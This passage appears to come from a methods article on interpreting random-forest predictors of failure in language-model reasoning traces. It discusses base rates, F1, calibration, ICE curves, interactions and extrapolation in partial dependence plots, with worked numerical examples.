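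Whether checking helps also depends on what the problem requires. To prove that a formula is satisfiable, a model needs only one assignment that works, so checking candidates makes sense. To prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, it has to rule out every assignment, usually by splitting the problem into cases and deriving a contradiction in each. Sourav and Balwani found that when models wrongly declared unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable, their traces contained more checking of candidates and less searching for contradictions. After they removed all features related to the answer, the remaining features still separated these traces from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.80 for both Llama models and 0.91 for OLMo2-13B. When they used only the sentences before the answer, the AUROC dropped to between 0.51 and 0.57, so the features were useful for explaining a failure afterwards but hardly for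 predicting it.

Sourav and Balwani then gave Llama3-70B the same unsatisfiable formulas with a prompt that told it to split into cases and look for contradictions. Its accuracy rose from 13 to 85 per cent. With a prompt that only asked for another careful attempt, accuracy was 10 per cent. The successful prompt was also longer and more detailed, which may explain some of the gain.

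## How good must the predictor be before its curves mean anything?

Software will draw a partial dependence plot (PDP) even for a predictor that has learned nothing useful. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, trained boosted trees to predict a target from 20 noise features unrelated to it. The trees fitted chance patterns in a small training set, so SHAP values showed that their predictions depended on the features, even though none of the features helped predict the target on new data. PDPs for such a model can rise and fall and describe the model correctly, but they contain no information about the target.

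A curve for word count is evidence about failed reasoning only if the predictor can tell failed traces from correct ones in data it did not train on.

### Accuracy and the base rate

Accuracy is hard to interpret without the base rate. DeepSeek-R1 solved 94 per cent of the single CRUXEval functions, so labelling every trace "right" would be 94 per cent accurate. The forest that Fang and colleagues trained for this task is 88 per cent accurate, six points lower.

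The table gives each forest's accuracy, followed in brackets by the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome. The bracketed numbers come from the language models' success rates, which for CodeLingua are averaged over its three language pairs.

| Forest | Single programs | Chains of two | Chains of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRUXEval, R1 | 0.88 (0.94) | 0.75 (0.79) | 0.73 (0.79) |
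| CRUXEval, QwQ | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.77 (0.75) | 0.74 (0.72) |
| SAFIM, R1 | 0.79 (0.69) | 0.83 (0.83) | 0.81 (0.84) |
| SAFIM, QwQ | 0.79 (0.51) | 0.74 (0.87) | 0.71 (0.91) |
| CodeLingua, R1 | 0.73 (0.78) | 0.75 (0.77) | 0.76 (0.74) |
| CodeLingua, QwQ | 0.68 (0.64) | 0.68 (0.53) | 0.65 (0.63) |

The forests are more accurate than the guess in nine of the 18 cases, less accurate in eight and equal in one. The column for single programs matters most for the PDPs, because the forests trained only on single programs. The SAFIM forest for QwQ does best there, at 0.79 against 0.51 for the guess, so its curves for length and lexical diversity describe a predictor that detects a real signal. The evidence on code analysis is weaker. The CRUXEval curve for analysis rate comes from the R1 forest, which is less accurate than the guess. Of the two CodeLingua forests, one is less accurate than the guess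 and the other is more accurate by four points.

The comparison is a strict test in the columns for chains, because the forests were trained only on single programs. R1 solved most single SAFIM tasks but few chains of three. Someone who had seen only the single programs would guess "right" every time and be correct for 16 per cent of these chains, while the forest was correct for 81 per cent. The lack of training on chains doesn't explain the forest's weaker result for QwQ. QwQ already failed slightly more than half of the single SAFIM tasks, so the same person would guess "wrong" every time and be correct for 91 per cent of the chains, compared with 71 per cent for the forest.

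The held-out data may also have a different mix of outcomes from the whole benchmark. One fifth of CRUXEval is 160 traces, of which about nine should be R1 failures. The guess would be only 88 per cent accurate if there were 19 failures. A random split would very rarely produce that many, though a deliberately balanced test set could.

### Catching failures

A forest can also be useful when it is less accurate than always predicting success. For example, two imaginary forests classify the same 160 traces, nine of which failed, so always predicting success would be 94 per cent accurate. The first forest flags 22 traces as failures and is right about six. The second flags ten traces, none of which failed, and misses all nine failures. Each forest makes 19 mistakes, so both are 88 per cent accurate. But 27 per cent of the traces flagged by the first forest failed, almost five times the overall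 failure rate, so only its flags help identify failures.

The F1 score for failures tells them apart. It combines precision, the share of flagged traces that really failed, with recall, the share of failed traces that the forest flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The useful forest has a precision of 0.27 and a recall of 0.67, which gives an F1 of 0.39. The other forest catches no failures, so its F1 is 0. F1 excludes correct traces that a forest doesn't flag as failures, so a large number of easy cases cannot raise the score.

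Fang and colleagues report F1 for a separate experiment, in which they trained a forest on 15 per cent of the traces from every level of all three benchmarks. On R1's single CRUXEval functions, this pooled forest reached an accuracy of 0.94, the highest in the experiment. Its F1 was 0.97 for correct traces and 0.00 for incorrect ones, the same scores as a program that labels every trace correct.

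The same experiment had much better results on QwQ's CodeLingua chains of three, where the predictor's accuracy was 0.88 against a base rate of about 0.63, and its F1 was 0.88 for both outcomes.

The experiment's weighted F1 also provides a check on the base rates, because it averages the F1 scores for the two outcomes according to how common each outcome is. For R1's SAFIM pairs, F1 is 0.90 for failures, 0.22 for successes and 0.78 for the weighted average, so failures must make up about 82 per cent of the test traces. The results table for the language models implies 83 per cent. Most of the other cases agree about as well, so the table's base rates are a fair comparison for the pooled forest. The same check isn't possible for the six forests behind the PDPs, which have only accuracies.

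Pooled training raised accuracy from 0.65 to 0.88 on QwQ's CodeLingua chains of three, and from 0.71 to 0.88 on its SAFIM chains of three. The SAFIM gain may come mostly from learning that nearly all these chains fail, since 0.88 is still below the base rate of 0.91. The CodeLingua gain is too large to explain that way, so the experiment only partly supports Fang and colleagues' conclusion that training on chains adds little and that single programs already teach a forest the main signs of failure.

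### A classifier 0.3 points above its baseline

Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026), in *The Communication Bottleneck*, knowingly interpreted a classifier that barely beat its base rate. They had one language model turn an arithmetic expression into a word problem and another recover the expression from the text. They then used boosted trees to predict whether the round trip would succeed, from features such as the sizes of the two models, the depth of the expression and the share of mathematical words in the text. The classifier was 88.1 per cent accurate, compared with 87.8 per cent for always predicting failure.

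Suau and colleagues call the improvement modest and argue that the classifier is useful for its SHAP values. The AUROC of 0.81 they also report is a better defence. If a classifier gives some round trips a 2 per cent chance of success and others a 40 per cent chance, it predicts failure for all of them and is exactly as accurate as always guessing failure. The difference between 2 and 40 per cent can still be real, and a PDP on the probability scale would show it.

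But an AUROC measures the whole predictor, and its signal may come from features other than the one plotted. In this classifier, the sizes of the two language models account for 57 per cent of SHAP attribution, and the three measures of the expression's structure for about 22 per cent. The AUROC could therefore be high mainly because large models do better than small ones. For one structural measure, which counts how often an expression nests a calculation on its right-hand side, Suau and colleagues also checked the result without the classifier. Among expressions of equal depth, those with more right-hand nesting had lower success, with an average rank correlation of −0.48. This is stronger evidence than the measure's 4.6 per cent share of the attribution.

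Researchers who study reasoning traces could do the same by comparing failure rates directly among similar traces, or by retraining the predictor without a feature to see how much the AUROC falls. No single AUROC makes every curve trustworthy, because even when a predictor reaches 0.90, nearly all of that performance may come from features that nobody plotted. A predictor with an AUROC of only 0.65 may still have found one weak but real relationship.

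### Whether the heights are real probabilities

A predictor that ranks traces well by risk can support a claim about a curve's direction, but a claim about the curve's height requires the predictor to be at least calibrated. This means that about 20 per cent of the traces with a predicted risk of 0.2 fail, and likewise for other values. Without calibration, a PDP that rises from 0.2 to 0.5 may not mean that 30 more traces in a hundred fail, as a reader would naturally conclude.

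When failures are rare, researchers often balance the training data so that the classifier doesn't ignore them. They discard correct traces (undersampling), copy failed ones (oversampling), or use SMOTE, which creates artificial cases between real ones. Balancing damages calibration because the classifier trains on data where half the traces fail, so its predicted risks are too high for the real mix of traces.

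R1's CRUXEval traces include about 47 failures and 753 successes. If a researcher kept all the failures and only one success in 16, the odds of failure in the training data would be 16 times too high. Dividing the predicted odds by 16 corrects this. A predicted risk of 0.5 becomes about 0.06, and 0.8 becomes 0.2, so a curve that rises from 50 to 80 per cent corresponds to a rise from about 6 to 20 per cent. Because a PDP averages predictions, the correction has to be applied to each prediction before averaging.

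Even this correction may fail for forests. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) found that when a forest is trained on undersampled data, its average predicted risk changes with settings such as the number of features it considers at each split.

In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) measured how resampling affects calibration on five datasets, using random forests and boosted trees. Liu sorted the predictions into ten bins and averaged the gap between the predicted risk and the actual share of cases in each bin. The average gap was 0.052 without balancing, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. The AUROC changed by less than 0.02, so a researcher who checked only ranking would have missed the problem.

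On the most unbalanced dataset, undersampling raised the gap from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the training set shrinking to about 50 cases, but the control experiment also used a balanced sample of that size, so it can't separate the effect of the small sample from that of balancing. Balancing R1's CRUXEval training data by undersampling would leave about 75 traces.

Sources disagree somewhat about how well recalibration repairs the damage. Liu reduced SMOTE's gap from 0.061 to 0.021 with Platt scaling, which uses separate data to fit an S-shaped curve from predicted to actual risk. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review, describes simulations in which recalibration could not always repair the damage, and in which models trained without balancing were at least as well calibrated in every scenario. It points out that lowering the cut-off for flagging cases has the same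 benefit as balancing, without changing the probabilities. This suits a PDP well, because the plot is computed from the probabilities and does not depend on the cut-off.

### Training traces or held-out traces

A predictor needs to be tested on held-out data, because an overfitted forest can predict the traces it trained on very well and still do poorly on new ones. In a simulation by Molnar and colleagues, a random forest had a low error on its training data but a much higher one on new data, and its PDPs were jagged. A support vector machine had a low error on both, and its PDPs came closest to the true curves.

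Which traces to average over in the PDP is a separate choice. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, divide the error of a PDP into four parts. Model bias is the learning method's systematic error, and model variance is how much the curve changes from one training set to another. Estimation bias can arise when the PDP averages over the training data. Estimation variance comes from averaging over a limited number of cases. At each value of the feature, it equals the variance of the ICE curves' heights divided by the number of cases.

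If the ICE curves for word count have a standard deviation of 0.2 at some point, averaging over 160 held-out traces gives a small standard error of about 0.016, and averaging over 640 training traces reduces it to about 0.008. If word count has no interactions with other features, the ICE curves are parallel, and this error moves the whole partial dependence curve up or down without changing its shape.

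In simulations with known true curves, Heiß and colleagues found that computing the curves on the training data added no noticeable bias, even for models that overfitted. Cross-validation often worked better than using either the training data or a single held-out set. It trains five models, each on four fifths of the data, computes each model's curve on the remaining fifth, and averages the five curves. For one feature in overfitted boosted trees, the variance of the curve was 0.086 with training data, 0.112 with a held-out fifth and 0.046 with cross-validation. These simulations had at most seven features and did not include random forests, so they are only a rough guide for a random forest with 54 features.

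### When the labeller has seen the right answer

Testing on held-out data doesn't reveal outcome leakage, where a feature contains information about the outcome that would be missing when the predictor is in use. Suppose a language model labels each segment of a trace as sound or faulty, and its prompt includes the right answer. It can label a segment faulty just because the segment leads to a different answer. The share of segments labeled faulty would then predict failure almost perfectly in both training and held-out data, with a high AUROC and a steep PDP. The feature would predict failure much less well in use, when the right answer isn't available.

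A capable labelling model may also solve the problem itself, especially if the problem is a short CRUXEval function. A label such as "bug fixing" could then partly reflect the labeller's assessment of the answer. The predictor could still work well, because this assessment would also be available when the predictor is in use, but the curve would describe the labeller's assessment more than the structure of the reasoning. Researchers can test for this by hiding the final answer from the labeller, relabelling the traces, and checking whether the AUROC falls and the curve flattens.

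Even a simple count, such as trace length, can produce a misleading curve. Traces that hit the token limit are among the longest, and they often fail automatically because they have no final answer. The rise in predicted failure at the right-hand end of a length curve may therefore reflect little more than the token limit. Redrawing the curve without the unfinished traces would show how much of the rise remains.

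### Equally accurate predictors, different curves

Two predictors can agree on every recorded trace and still have different PDPs, as the four-trace example showed. In practice, researchers compare predictors with nearly equal accuracy. They call a group of such predictors a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film about conflicting accounts of one event.

Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025), in *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, trained up to 22 models on each of 35 regression datasets and kept those whose error was within 5 per cent of the best model's. On a dataset about forest fires, they kept 21 of 22 models. The best model's curve showed predicted damage falling slightly as temperature rose, but the average curve across all the kept models rose clearly. Plotting only the best model would therefore have given the opposite direction to most of the others. When nearly every model performs equally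 well, one likely reason is that none of them can predict much.

Cavus and colleagues summarize the disagreement by drawing a confidence band around the average curve and measuring how much of the best model's curve lies inside it. This coverage was below 70 per cent in most datasets, and lower where more of the models qualified. That is partly because the band describes the uncertainty of an average, so it tends to narrow as the set grows, and a single model's curve can easily fall outside it. With only two models, the band usually covers both curves, and four of the datasets with two qualifying models have a coverage of exactly 100 per cent.

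Drawing every model's curve on the same axes avoids this difficulty. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) does this and treats agreement between the curves as strong evidence of a stable effect, and divergence as a sign that the data don't settle the effect. The set should include different kinds of model, because similar models can share the same mistake. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) found on all its datasets that the kind of model can substantially change which features matter most. All six predictors that Fang and colleagues plotted are random forests, so logistic regression or boosted trees on the same 54 features would be an easy and informative addition.

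### Error bands from refitting

Even with one kind of model, a different sample of traces would have produced a different curve. Molnar and colleagues simulated a feature with no effect and trained a forest on 100 cases. A single forest's PDP can suggest an effect in such data by chance, so they drew ten new samples and trained a new forest on each to see how much the curve could vary by chance.

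Researchers with only one dataset can imitate this by resampling it. They train the predictor on, say, a random 80 per cent of the traces, draw its PDP on the other 20 per cent, and repeat the process 15 times. If a question has several traces, those traces should all go on the same side of each split. Molnar, Freiesleben and König call the average of the 15 curves the learner-PD, and the spread between the curves gives the error band.

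The obvious formula makes this band too narrow because it divides the variance between the curves by 15, as if the 15 samples were independent, when they share most of their traces. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) recommends a correction and a band based on the t-distribution. The usual correction replaces 1/15 with 1/15 plus the ratio of held-out to training traces, which is 0.25 here. If the curves have a standard deviation of 0.03 at some word count, the correction widens the 95 per cent band from about ±0.017 to ±0.036. A rise of 0.03 in the PDP would look solid with the narrow band but doubtful with the corrected one.

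Refitting the predictor cannot reveal an error that every refit repeats. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) notes that a band built from refits covers the true curve only if the learning method is unbiased, which nobody can test on real data. In one simulation by Heiß and colleagues with two strongly correlated features, the PDPs of well-tuned boosted trees varied little between refits, with a standard deviation of about 0.11, but their average was off by about 0.54. With eight times as much data, the standard deviation fell to about 0.06, but the average was still off by 0.42.

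## What does averaging over traces hide?

A PDP can come from an accurate predictor, barely change between refits, and still describe none of the traces it averages over. This happens when features interact. If checking raises the predicted risk for some traces and lowers it for others, the two effects can cancel in the average.

Suppose a failure predictor uses two features, the share of checking steps in a trace and whether the problem is easy or hard. On easy problems, frequent checking signals confusion, so the predicted chance of failure rises from 0.2 with little checking to 0.5 with a lot. On hard problems, checking catches mistakes, so it falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

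| Curve | Little checking | A lot of checking | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy problems | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| Hard problems | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| PDP, 50% easy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| PDP, 80% easy | 0.32 | 0.50 | +0.18 |
| PDP, 20% easy | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.18 |

With equal numbers of easy and hard problems, the PDP is flat because checking raises the prediction by 0.3 on easy problems and lowers it by 0.3 on hard ones. A reader would wrongly conclude that the predictor ignores checking. With the same predictor, the PDP rises by 0.18 (0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3) if 80 per cent of the problems are easy, and falls by 0.18 if 20 per cent are.

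Importance scores can help detect effects that a flat PDP hides. Molnar and colleagues point out that the score from shuffling a feature includes the importance of its interactions. Checking would get a high score here, and a high score alongside a flat PDP is a good reason to look further.

### The same predictor with different traces

A PDP therefore depends on both the predictor and the reference set, which is the set of traces that supply the values of all the other features. For example, the forests of Fang and colleagues could produce different curves when averaged over traces from chains of three programs, because those traces have different lengths, vocabularies and trees.

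Balancing the data also changes the reference set. If a researcher discards most of the correct traces, hard problems are probably overrepresented in the remaining data. Correcting the predicted odds fixes the individual predictions, but the average still gives hard problems too much weight. Averaging over the original traces avoids this overweighting.

Two studies with identical predictors could report opposite slopes for checking just because one used harder problems. Published curves are hard to compare unless both papers describe their reference sets.

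### One curve per trace

The most direct remedy is to look at the ICE curves, one per trace, before averaging them. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2014) introduced plots that draw these curves on the same axes and mark each trace's real feature value on its curve. In the example, half the curves rise from 0.2, half fall from 0.8, and all meet at 0.5. ICE curves extrapolate just as PDPs do, and the marks show how far each curve extends from its trace's real value.

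If the curves for individual traces are parallel, the feature has the same effect on every trace, as in an additive predictor. Curves that cross or spread apart indicate an interaction. Whether the curves are parallel depends on the vertical scale. For example, a logistic regression without interaction terms has parallel curves in log-odds but not in probability.

When curves start at very different heights, it is hard to see whether they are parallel. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also draw a centred version, which subtracts from each curve its value at one point, usually the feature's minimum or maximum. If the curves are centred at the minimum, each starts at zero and ends at the total change in that trace's prediction. In the checking example, the centred curves end at +0.3 or −0.3.

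A third version, the derivative ICE plot, shows the slope of each curve. The slope curves coincide when there are no interactions. Interactions spread them out, and a second panel plots their standard deviation to show where along the feature the spread is largest. This method is awkward for forests because their curves are flat except where they jump. Goldstein and colleagues smooth each curve before taking its slope, so the result depends partly on the smoothing.

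One of their simulations has the same structure as the checking example. The outcome is

Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂·1(X₃ ≥ 0) + noise

where 1(X₃ ≥ 0) equals 1 if X₃ is at least zero and 0 otherwise. The three features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so the slope of X₂ is −5 in about half the cases and +5 in the rest. Goldstein and colleagues trained boosted trees on 1,000 cases. The PDP for X₂ suggested no meaningful relationship, while the ICE plot showed one bundle of rising lines and one of falling lines. The derivative plot for X₃ placed the interaction between −0.025 and 0.025, very close to the true switch at zero.

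Goldstein and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data from 156 patients who received cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine for depression. The partial dependence plot for treatment was flat. But for individual patients, switching from therapy to the drug changed the predicted score on a standard depression scale by between −3 and +3 points, a clinically large range. When they coloured each patient's curve by marital status, they saw that the model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

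### Could the crossing curves be noise?

Curves can also cross because the predictor has overfitted. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a review of such methods, warns that apparent differences between patients' curves may come from noise or limited data. Goldstein and colleagues propose a visual test, which works like a police line-up:

1. Fit a model that has no interaction between the chosen feature and the others, and record its errors.
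2. Shuffle the errors, or flip their signs at random, and add them back to the model's predictions. This gives artificial outcomes without the interaction.
3. Train the original kind of predictor on these outcomes and draw its ICE plot.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 19 such plots, and hide the real one among them.
5. Ask someone to pick the plot that looks different.

If there is no interaction, the person has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot, so a correct choice is significant at the 5 per cent level. The real plot for the depression data was easy to find. For a neural network that predicted the quality of white wines from their acidity and other measurements, the real plot was easy to confuse with one of the artificial ones. Goldstein and colleagues call the evidence modest.

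The procedure assumes a numerical outcome. When the outcome is whether an answer is right or wrong, an analyst could instead draw each artificial outcome at random, using the probability that the model without interactions predicts.

### Grouping similar curves

With hundreds of traces, the lines in an ICE plot overlap. *SpICE* (2023) recommends drawing a stratified sample of partly transparent lines. This makes the plot cleaner but doesn't identify the feature that makes the curves differ. Colouring the lines by problem difficulty works if the analyst already suspects that feature, but in a table of 54 features, all 53 that aren't being plotted are candidates.

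*VINE* (Britton, 2019) automates the search. It groups ICE curves with similar slopes and draws the average of each group. It then finds the single yes-or-no question that best separates each group from the other cases, and merges groups with nearly the same question. In hourly bicycle rental data, the overall curve for time of day peaks at the morning and evening rush hours. VINE found a group without the pronounced peaks and described it as non-working days. For the checking example, it should find two groups and describe them as easy and hard problems.

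The program compares every pair of curves for every feature. For 640 traces and 54 features, that is about 11 million comparisons, and using ten times as many traces would multiply the number by about a hundred. Britton reports that datasets above 50,000 rows take at least several minutes, so computing time is a minor obstacle for most trace studies. Categories and features derived from text are a bigger obstacle, because converting them into many yes-or-no columns can produce a confusing array of features.

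VINE's groups can also be poor. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, object that the analyst has to choose the number of groups, and that the groups' descriptions can overlap because VINE finds each one separately. In their simulation, VINE separated the curves well when they asked for two groups, but when they asked for five, which VINE merged into three, some groups still mixed curves of different shapes.

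REPID splits the cases by one feature at a time, choosing the split that makes the centred ICE curves within each part most alike. In the same simulation, the first split removed 83.5 per cent of the variation between curves and the next two removed another 14 per cent. All three used the features that truly interacted. The reduction was smaller on real data from the Titanic, where splits by sex, class, fare and port removed 64 per cent of the variation in the curves for the effect of age on predicted survival. Among men in the middle and lower classes, predicted survival fell steeply from childhood to the age of 20 to 30, while for women in the upper and middle classes it stayed high at every age.

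REPID generally finds different groups for each feature, so 54 features could require 54 sets of groups. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to find one set of groups for several features.

### Two-feature plots among 54 features

A two-feature plot of checking and difficulty would show the interaction as a surface that rises along one edge and falls along the other, but the analyst has to know which pair to plot. On a grid of 20 by 20 values with 640 traces, one pair requires 256,000 predictions. All 1,431 pairs require about 366 million, compared with 691,200 for the 54 single-feature curves. A computer can make that many predictions, but nobody can read 1,431 surfaces carefully. Each surface also averages over the other 52 features, so it can hide an interaction among three features, and there are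 24,804 possible triples.

Analysts often rank feature pairs first with the H-statistic, which measures how far a two-feature surface departs from the sum of the two single-feature curves. It has no agreed threshold for a strong interaction. It measures the interaction as a share of the pair's total effect, so it can be high just because the features do little on their own. In one simulation in *REPID*, two pairs both scored close to 1 although one interaction was twice as strong as the other.

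A quicker first step is to compute one number per feature that measures how much its ICE curves differ in shape. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses the square root of the average variance between the curves. In the checking example with equal numbers of easy and hard problems, this measure is 0.15 after centring each curve on its own mean, even though the PDP is flat. An analyst could sort 54 such numbers and draw ICE plots only for the features with the largest values.

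### Separate curves for benchmark, model and difficulty

In reasoning traces, some of the most likely interactions are between a feature and the benchmark, the language model or the difficulty of the problem, so researchers should draw separate curves for these groups by default. Fang and colleagues could see the opposite curves for code analysis only because they did not pool the benchmarks. But each of their forests still mixes tasks of different difficulty, such as translation into C and translation into Fortran, which R1 failed far more often.

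The simplest way to separate them is to keep one predictor and average its ICE curves within each group. Small groups do little harm because, as Heiß and colleagues show, a PDP's shape depends on which traces it averages only if the feature interacts with others. In the checking example, the change in a PDP averaged over 100 random traces from an even mix has a standard error of 0.03. Among easy problems, the centred curves are identical, so even ten traces give the predictor's curve exactly.

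However, these curves can only show differences that the predictor has learned. If difficulty is not one of the features, the predictor has to infer it from others, such as length. The curves for easy and hard problems may then look alike even if checking works differently on them. The measure of difficulty must not use the trace's own outcome. It could be the number of chained programs or the failure rate of other models on the same question.

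Training a separate predictor for each group avoids this, but small groups make the curves much less reliable, usually because they contain too few failures. R1's success rates are consistent with 250 tasks per language pair, which would mean about 15 failures for Java to C, 44 for Python to C and 104 for Java to Fortran. With a fifth of the traces held out, a forest for Java to C would learn from about 12 failures, so a few unusual traces could determine whether a curve rises or falls.

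A reasonable compromise is to train one predictor on all the traces, with the group as a feature, and to show the number of failures next to each group's curve. When a group has few failures, the forest's curve for it will tend to resemble those of the larger groups, so similar curves are weak evidence that a feature works the same way everywhere. Researchers should also choose the groups before looking at the curves. Two models, three benchmarks and three levels make 18 groups. With six features each, that gives 108 curves, some of which will probably slope the wrong way by chance.

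## What goes wrong when trace features cannot vary separately?

Separate curves for easy and hard problems reveal interactions, but each curve is still computed by changing one feature while holding the other 53 at their recorded values. That is reasonable only if the feature can change on its own, and many trace features can't. Longer traces usually have more segments, and more segments always mean a larger tree. If only one of these numbers changes, the predictor has to make predictions for traces unlike any it was trained on.

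### Correlation and definition

In the CRUXEval traces that Fang and colleagues collected from R1, longer traces tend to contain more mental execution, but R1 could still write a long trace that rarely steps through the code. A large collection will probably contain a few such traces, and a predictor can learn from them whether length or mental execution matters more.

Other features depend on each other by definition, so collecting more traces will never separate them. A PDP ignores these definitions and can create impossible traces:

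| Features | How they are related | Impossible trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total nodes and internal nodes | Internal nodes are part of the total | 20 nodes, of which 40 are internal |
| Depth, nodes and depth per node | The third is the first divided by the second | Depth of 8, 100 nodes, 0.8 per node |
| Length, segments and average segment length | The first is the product of the other two | 5,000 words in 10 segments of 50 words |
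| Shares of the labels | They add up to 1 | 70% mental execution and 50% code analysis |

The branching factor is also tied to the node counts, though less obviously. Every node in a tree except the root has exactly one parent, so the average number of branches per internal node is (nodes − 1) / internal nodes. A tree with 65 nodes, 40 of them internal, has an average of 1.6. Changing any one of these three numbers requires changing at least one of the others.

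Features that cannot vary separately account for much of the forests' total feature importance. In QwQ's CodeLingua forest, the top eight features make up 51 per cent of the total. Six of them, which together make up 38 per cent, count segments or nodes or are calculated from the shape of the tree.

Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, point out that a one-feature explanation may have no meaning when features are "mutually constitutive". Their example is population, GDP and GDP per capita. Nobody can say what happens when GDP per capita doubles while GDP and population stay the same. (Their own plots use a causal model to decide how the other features should change.)

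Label shares sum to 100 per cent, so the effect of raising one is defined only after the analyst decides which others fall. Suppose a trace is 50 per cent code analysis, 30 per cent mental execution and 20 per cent planning. Raising mental execution to 60 per cent could reduce code analysis to 20 per cent and leave planning alone, or it could shrink both in proportion, to about 29 and 11 per cent. The prediction may differ between the two cases. An ordinary partial dependence plot leaves the other shares at 50 and 20 per cent, so the total becomes 130 per cent.

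### What stays the same when a trace gets longer?

Lexical diversity is the number of different words divided by the total word count. In the four-trace example, trace A has 1,000 words and a diversity of 0.50, so it has 500 different words. When the PDP changes its length to 6,000 words and keeps everything else the same, including the diversity of 0.50, the trace must have 3,000 different words, six times as many as before.

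A researcher could just as well have recorded the number of different words instead of the diversity ratio. The four traces have 500, 800, 1,500 and 1,600 different words. The first section's predictor uses only diversity, returning 0.8 if it is below 0.30 and 0.2 otherwise, so its PDP for word count is flat when diversity is a feature.

If the feature is the number of different words instead, the predictor can apply the same rule by dividing that number by the word count. But changing the word count now changes the ratio. At 2,000 words, only trace A falls below 0.30 (500 / 2,000 = 0.25), and the average prediction is 0.35. At 6,000 words, all four traces fall below 0.30, and the average is 0.8. The PDP rises by 0.45, although the rule and its predictions for the real traces have not changed.

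A statement such as "length raises the predicted risk by 0.45" is incomplete without a list of the predictor's other features. Two research groups could train predictors that behave identically on the same traces and still publish different curves for length, because one group recorded a second feature as a ratio and the other group recorded it as a count.

### Predictions where there are no traces

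Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, shows how extrapolation distorts a PDP. Apley generated 200 points with two features, x₁ and x₂, that differed only by a little random noise. The outcome was exactly x₁ + x₂², so the correct curve is a straight line for x₁ and part of a parabola for x₂. Apley fitted a regression tree with 100 leaves, which was about the best size according to cross-validation.

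The PDP for x₁ was much too high at the low end. To find its height at x₁ = 0.2, the method combines 0.2 with every recorded value of x₂, including values near 0.9. No real point is near that combination, but the tree still predicts a value there, using a leaf that extends into the empty corner. If the points in that leaf are near (0.9, 0.9), the tree returns about 1.71, whereas the true value at (0.2, 0.9) is 1.01. The PDP for x₂ was too low at its low end for a similar reason.

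A predictor can be accurate on new data and still give an inaccurate PDP. In another simulation, Apley added noise to the outcome and trained a neural network on each of 50 new datasets. In cross-validation, the networks explained about 97 per cent of the variation in the outcome, close to the maximum possible with that noise. Many of their PDPs were still too inaccurate to be useful. Cross-validation tests a predictor only on points like those in the data, but the PDP also depends on predictions at points very different from them.

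Extrapolation can occur even when features are independent. Molnar and colleagues warn that an evenly spaced grid is a poor choice for a feature with outliers. If most traces have fewer than 5,000 words and a few looping ones have 30,000, most of the grid points fall in the nearly empty range between them. Using the feature's quantiles as grid points puts them where there are traces.

Checking a table of correlations before drawing the plots is sensible, but a correlation near zero doesn't prove that two features are independent. For example, the variety of labels in a trace is low when the share of code analysis is near 0 or 1 and can be high in between, so the correlation may be close to zero even though each feature limits the other. Molnar and colleagues recommend adding at least one measure that detects such curved relationships.

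### Three predictors that agree on every trace

The first section compared two predictors that agree on all four traces. One adds 0.3 for length and 0.3 for low diversity to a base of 0.2, and the other uses only diversity. A third predictor, which uses only length and returns 0.8 above 4,000 words and 0.2 otherwise, also agrees with them on these traces.

| Predictor | Rise in PDP for word count | Change in PDP as diversity falls | Prediction for 2,000 words, diversity 0.25 | Prediction for 6,000 words, diversity 0.50 |
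| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Length-only | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Diversity-only | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The two PDPs add up to 0.6 in every row. In the data, long, repetitive traces have a predicted risk 0.6 higher than short, varied ones, and the predictors differ in how they split that 0.6 between the two features.

A random forest can make this division almost by chance, because its random subsets of features lead some trees to split on word count and others on diversity. If half the trees use only word count and half use only diversity, their average is exactly the additive predictor. The forest's PDP for word count then rises by 0.3, but this rise reflects how often the trees split on each feature and is not evidence about how reasoning fails.

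Adding the number of characters as a redundant feature makes the rise even smaller. If a third of the trees split on each feature, the rise is only 0.2.

To tell the two predictors apart, an analyst needs the kinds of traces in the last two columns of the table, some short and repetitive and others long and varied. A failure rate of about half in each group would support the additive predictor, while rates of 20 and 80 per cent would support the length-only one. Even 25 traces per group would help, since the standard error of each failure rate would be at most 0.1. This test is impossible for features connected by definition, because no traces have the required combinations of values.

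Someone could also exploit this freedom deliberately. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, showed that a model can be modified to have a flat PDP for a feature it relies on, while nearly all its predictions for real cases stay the same. This worked in one simulation even though each pair of features had a correlation of only 0.3. They recommend drawing all the ICE curves with the PDP, which made the manipulation easier to see, and advise against using PDPs to certify that a model doesn't discriminate. For the same reason, a flat curve from a company isn't proof that its failure predictor ignores a feature.

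### Accumulated local effects

Apley's alternative to the PDP is the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot. It changes a feature only slightly, and only for cases that already have nearly the right value. It then adds up these small changes to draw a curve. For feature j at the value v, the height is

ALE_j(v) = Σ_{k ≤ k(v)} (1/n_k) Σ_{i in bin k} [f(z_k, x_{i,−j}) − f(z_{k−1}, x_{i,−j})] − c

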